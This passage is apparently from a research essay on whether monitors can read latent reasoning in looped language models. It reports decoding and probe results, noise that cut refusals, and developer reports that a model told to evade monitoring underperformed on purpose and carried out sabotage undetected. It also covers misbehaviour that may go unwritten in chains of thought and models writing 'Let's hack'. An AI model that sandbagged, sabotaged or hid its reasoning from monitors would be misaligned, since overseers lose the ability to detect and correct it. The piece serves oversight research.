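If the text is incomplete, a monitor could try to read the loop. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, published in October 2026, researchers at the Samsung AI Center recorded the latent state and decoded the next token after every iteration in eight models: Huginn, Parcae, a converted OLMo-2, LoopUS (a looped conversion of Qwen3), and four versions of Ouro.

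A state counted as settled if its last steps were less than a quarter the size of its first ones, a much looser test than reaching a fixed point. A token counted as decided once the top prediction stayed the same for the rest of the run. To judge whether later iterations helped, the researchers had each iteration predict the next token of the prompt, where the right answer is known.

| Model | States that settled | Answer tokens decided at iteration 1 | Effect of later iterations on predicting the prompt |
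|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 98–100% | 33% | steady gain, mostly by iteration 8 to 10 |
| Parcae, converted OLMo-2 | 98–100% | 76–89% | small early gain, then flat |
| LoopUS | 98–100% | 33% | large gain from one further iteration, then flat |
| Ouro 2.6B | 93–96% | 76–89% | best at iteration 4, then worse |
| Ouro 1.4B | 10–19% | 76–89% | best at iteration 3 or 4, then worse |
| Ouro 1.4B Thinking | 40–62% | 76–89% | mostly best at iteration 1 or 2, then worse |

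The early decisions suggest that most iterations only strengthen a choice the model has already made. But a loop could be useful only on the few hard tokens and still produce these averages, because most tokens in a written solution are easy to predict from the words before them.

The last row also needs careful interpretation. In Ouro 1.4B Thinking, the later iterations spoiled 9.1% of predictions that had been right at first and corrected only 7.0% that had been wrong. The larger Thinking model also got worse at predicting prompts, but it solved far more OlympiadBench problems with four iterations than with one. These models were trained to write solutions, so how well they predict the wording of a question is a poor measure of whether the extra iterations help.

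The researchers also tested how the loops respond to noise by adding random numbers to the loop's starting state at the prompt's last position. Huginn, Parcae and the converted OLMo-2 were almost unaffected by noise 50 times the size of the state. Ouro and LoopUS produced broken or unrelated text at four times the size. At twice the size, Ouro 1.4B still wrote fluently but refused only 25% of safety-related requests, down from 73%. The drop was mostly due to confusion. Of the 73 answers that were no longer refusals, 12 followed the harmful request, while 24 answered a harmless misreading of it and 25 began reasoning without ever answering.

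The comparison somewhat disadvantages Ouro and LoopUS because they have no input injection. Noise in their starting state damages the prompt itself, while the other three models receive a clean copy of the prompt at every iteration. An equally hard test of those three would have to disturb that copy.

### What a monitor could learn from the loop

Decoding after each iteration can show when a model reaches an answer and whether it later abandons one. In the Samsung study, an earlier iteration was right and the last one wrong for 3 to 11% of prompt tokens. A monitor could use such reversals to find places worth examining. But the decoded predictions are only guesses at the next token, and if that token is "the", they don't show why the model is writing the sentence. The decoder may also be unable to read some intermediate results. With Huginn, for example, two decoders gave different pictures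 of the same states. Wang and Reid's more sensitive lens is reliable over only about two of Huginn's iterations, and it fails at the boundary between Ouro's iterations.

Models without loops can also represent content that they don't write. Anthropic has found internal patterns in its Claude models that correspond to particular words and can be active when the model isn't writing those words. So a decoder that works on latent states would be useful for ordinary models too.

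The number of iterations before the state settles is easier to record, and an unusually long run might indicate a difficult or unfamiliar input, but the evidence for this is poor. In all eight models, the share of settled states changed by less than three percentage points between the easiest and hardest of five levels of mathematics problems. In tests by Viakhirev and colleagues, Huginn also took no longer on longer arithmetic problems. The count also doesn't indicate what the model is computing, so a harmful plan that took the usual number of iterations would look like any other computation. Nor does settling guarantee a correct answer, since TRM's state can settle at a wrong one on Sudoku.

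Probes come closest to what a monitor needs, because a developer can train one to detect something specific. For example, Claude sometimes writes that it suspects it is in a safety test, and Anthropic has raised the possibility that it also suspects this without writing it down. A probe might detect the unwritten suspicion, but only if someone thought to look for it and had reliable examples to train on. A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use in its decision, as may have happened with the Sudoku conflicts that researchers could read in HRM. In a looped model, a probe trained on the fourth iteration also may not work on the eighth, particularly in Ouro, whose states keep drifting.

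I expect probes to be most useful for narrow, well-understood risks, with activation patching to check that the detected state affects what the model does.

### What developers have said

OpenAI has said the most about this. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI found no evidence of messages hidden inside ordinary-looking text. The overview does not mention looping.

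Two days earlier, *The Information* had reported that Astra used recurrent depth. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Korbak's co-authors, replied that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Pachocki didn't deny the use of recurrence and that OpenAI gave no further detail when asked. The figure limits how much Astra can compute between tokens, but a factor of two may still matter. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a rough estimate that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of task a model can handle without written reasoning. That estimate comes from ordinary layers, and repeated ones probably add less.

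In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) says that monitorability is getting worse for three reasons that don't depend on architecture. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without writing out their reasoning. He proposes combining chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that have direct access to the network's internals.

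In November, Pachocki and colleagues added that "some architectural changes" also improve reasoning without a chain of thought (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). Architecture is therefore one of several contributors, and avoiding loops would not by itself keep reasoning in the text. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing how to move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring.

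The industry's shared commitments mostly concern training and disclosure. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises developers to publish monitorability evaluations and, all else equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice". Redwood Research wants companies to go further and regularly report externally verified information about how much latent reasoning their architectures allow. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators, covering the quality of the text and how well monitoring works, and finds that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind discloses all four.

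### Hidden reasoning and aims of its own

None of this shows that a model is searching, or that it has an aim its developers didn't choose. The small looped transformers that compute running totals write out none of their reasoning, but they carry out a fixed procedure. Cheng and Zhang's model probably does search without writing out its steps, but it compares what it finds with two candidates supplied in the question. A bad plan can also appear in readable text. Korbak and colleagues mention models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before misbehaving.

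Hubinger and colleagues worried about a network that searches using a criterion of its own. To find one, researchers would have to identify the alternatives in the network's state and whatever selects among them, then change the task and see whether the selection still follows the old criterion. Because the testers told the model to evade, Astra's evasion tests measure what it can hide when asked, not whether it has a criterion of its own.

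OpenAI's results show why the two questions need separate evidence. Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, yet it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The drop could mean Astra is better aligned, as OpenAI concludes. But if the flagging system relies on the chain of thought, some of the drop could come from misbehaviour that Astra no longer writes down.
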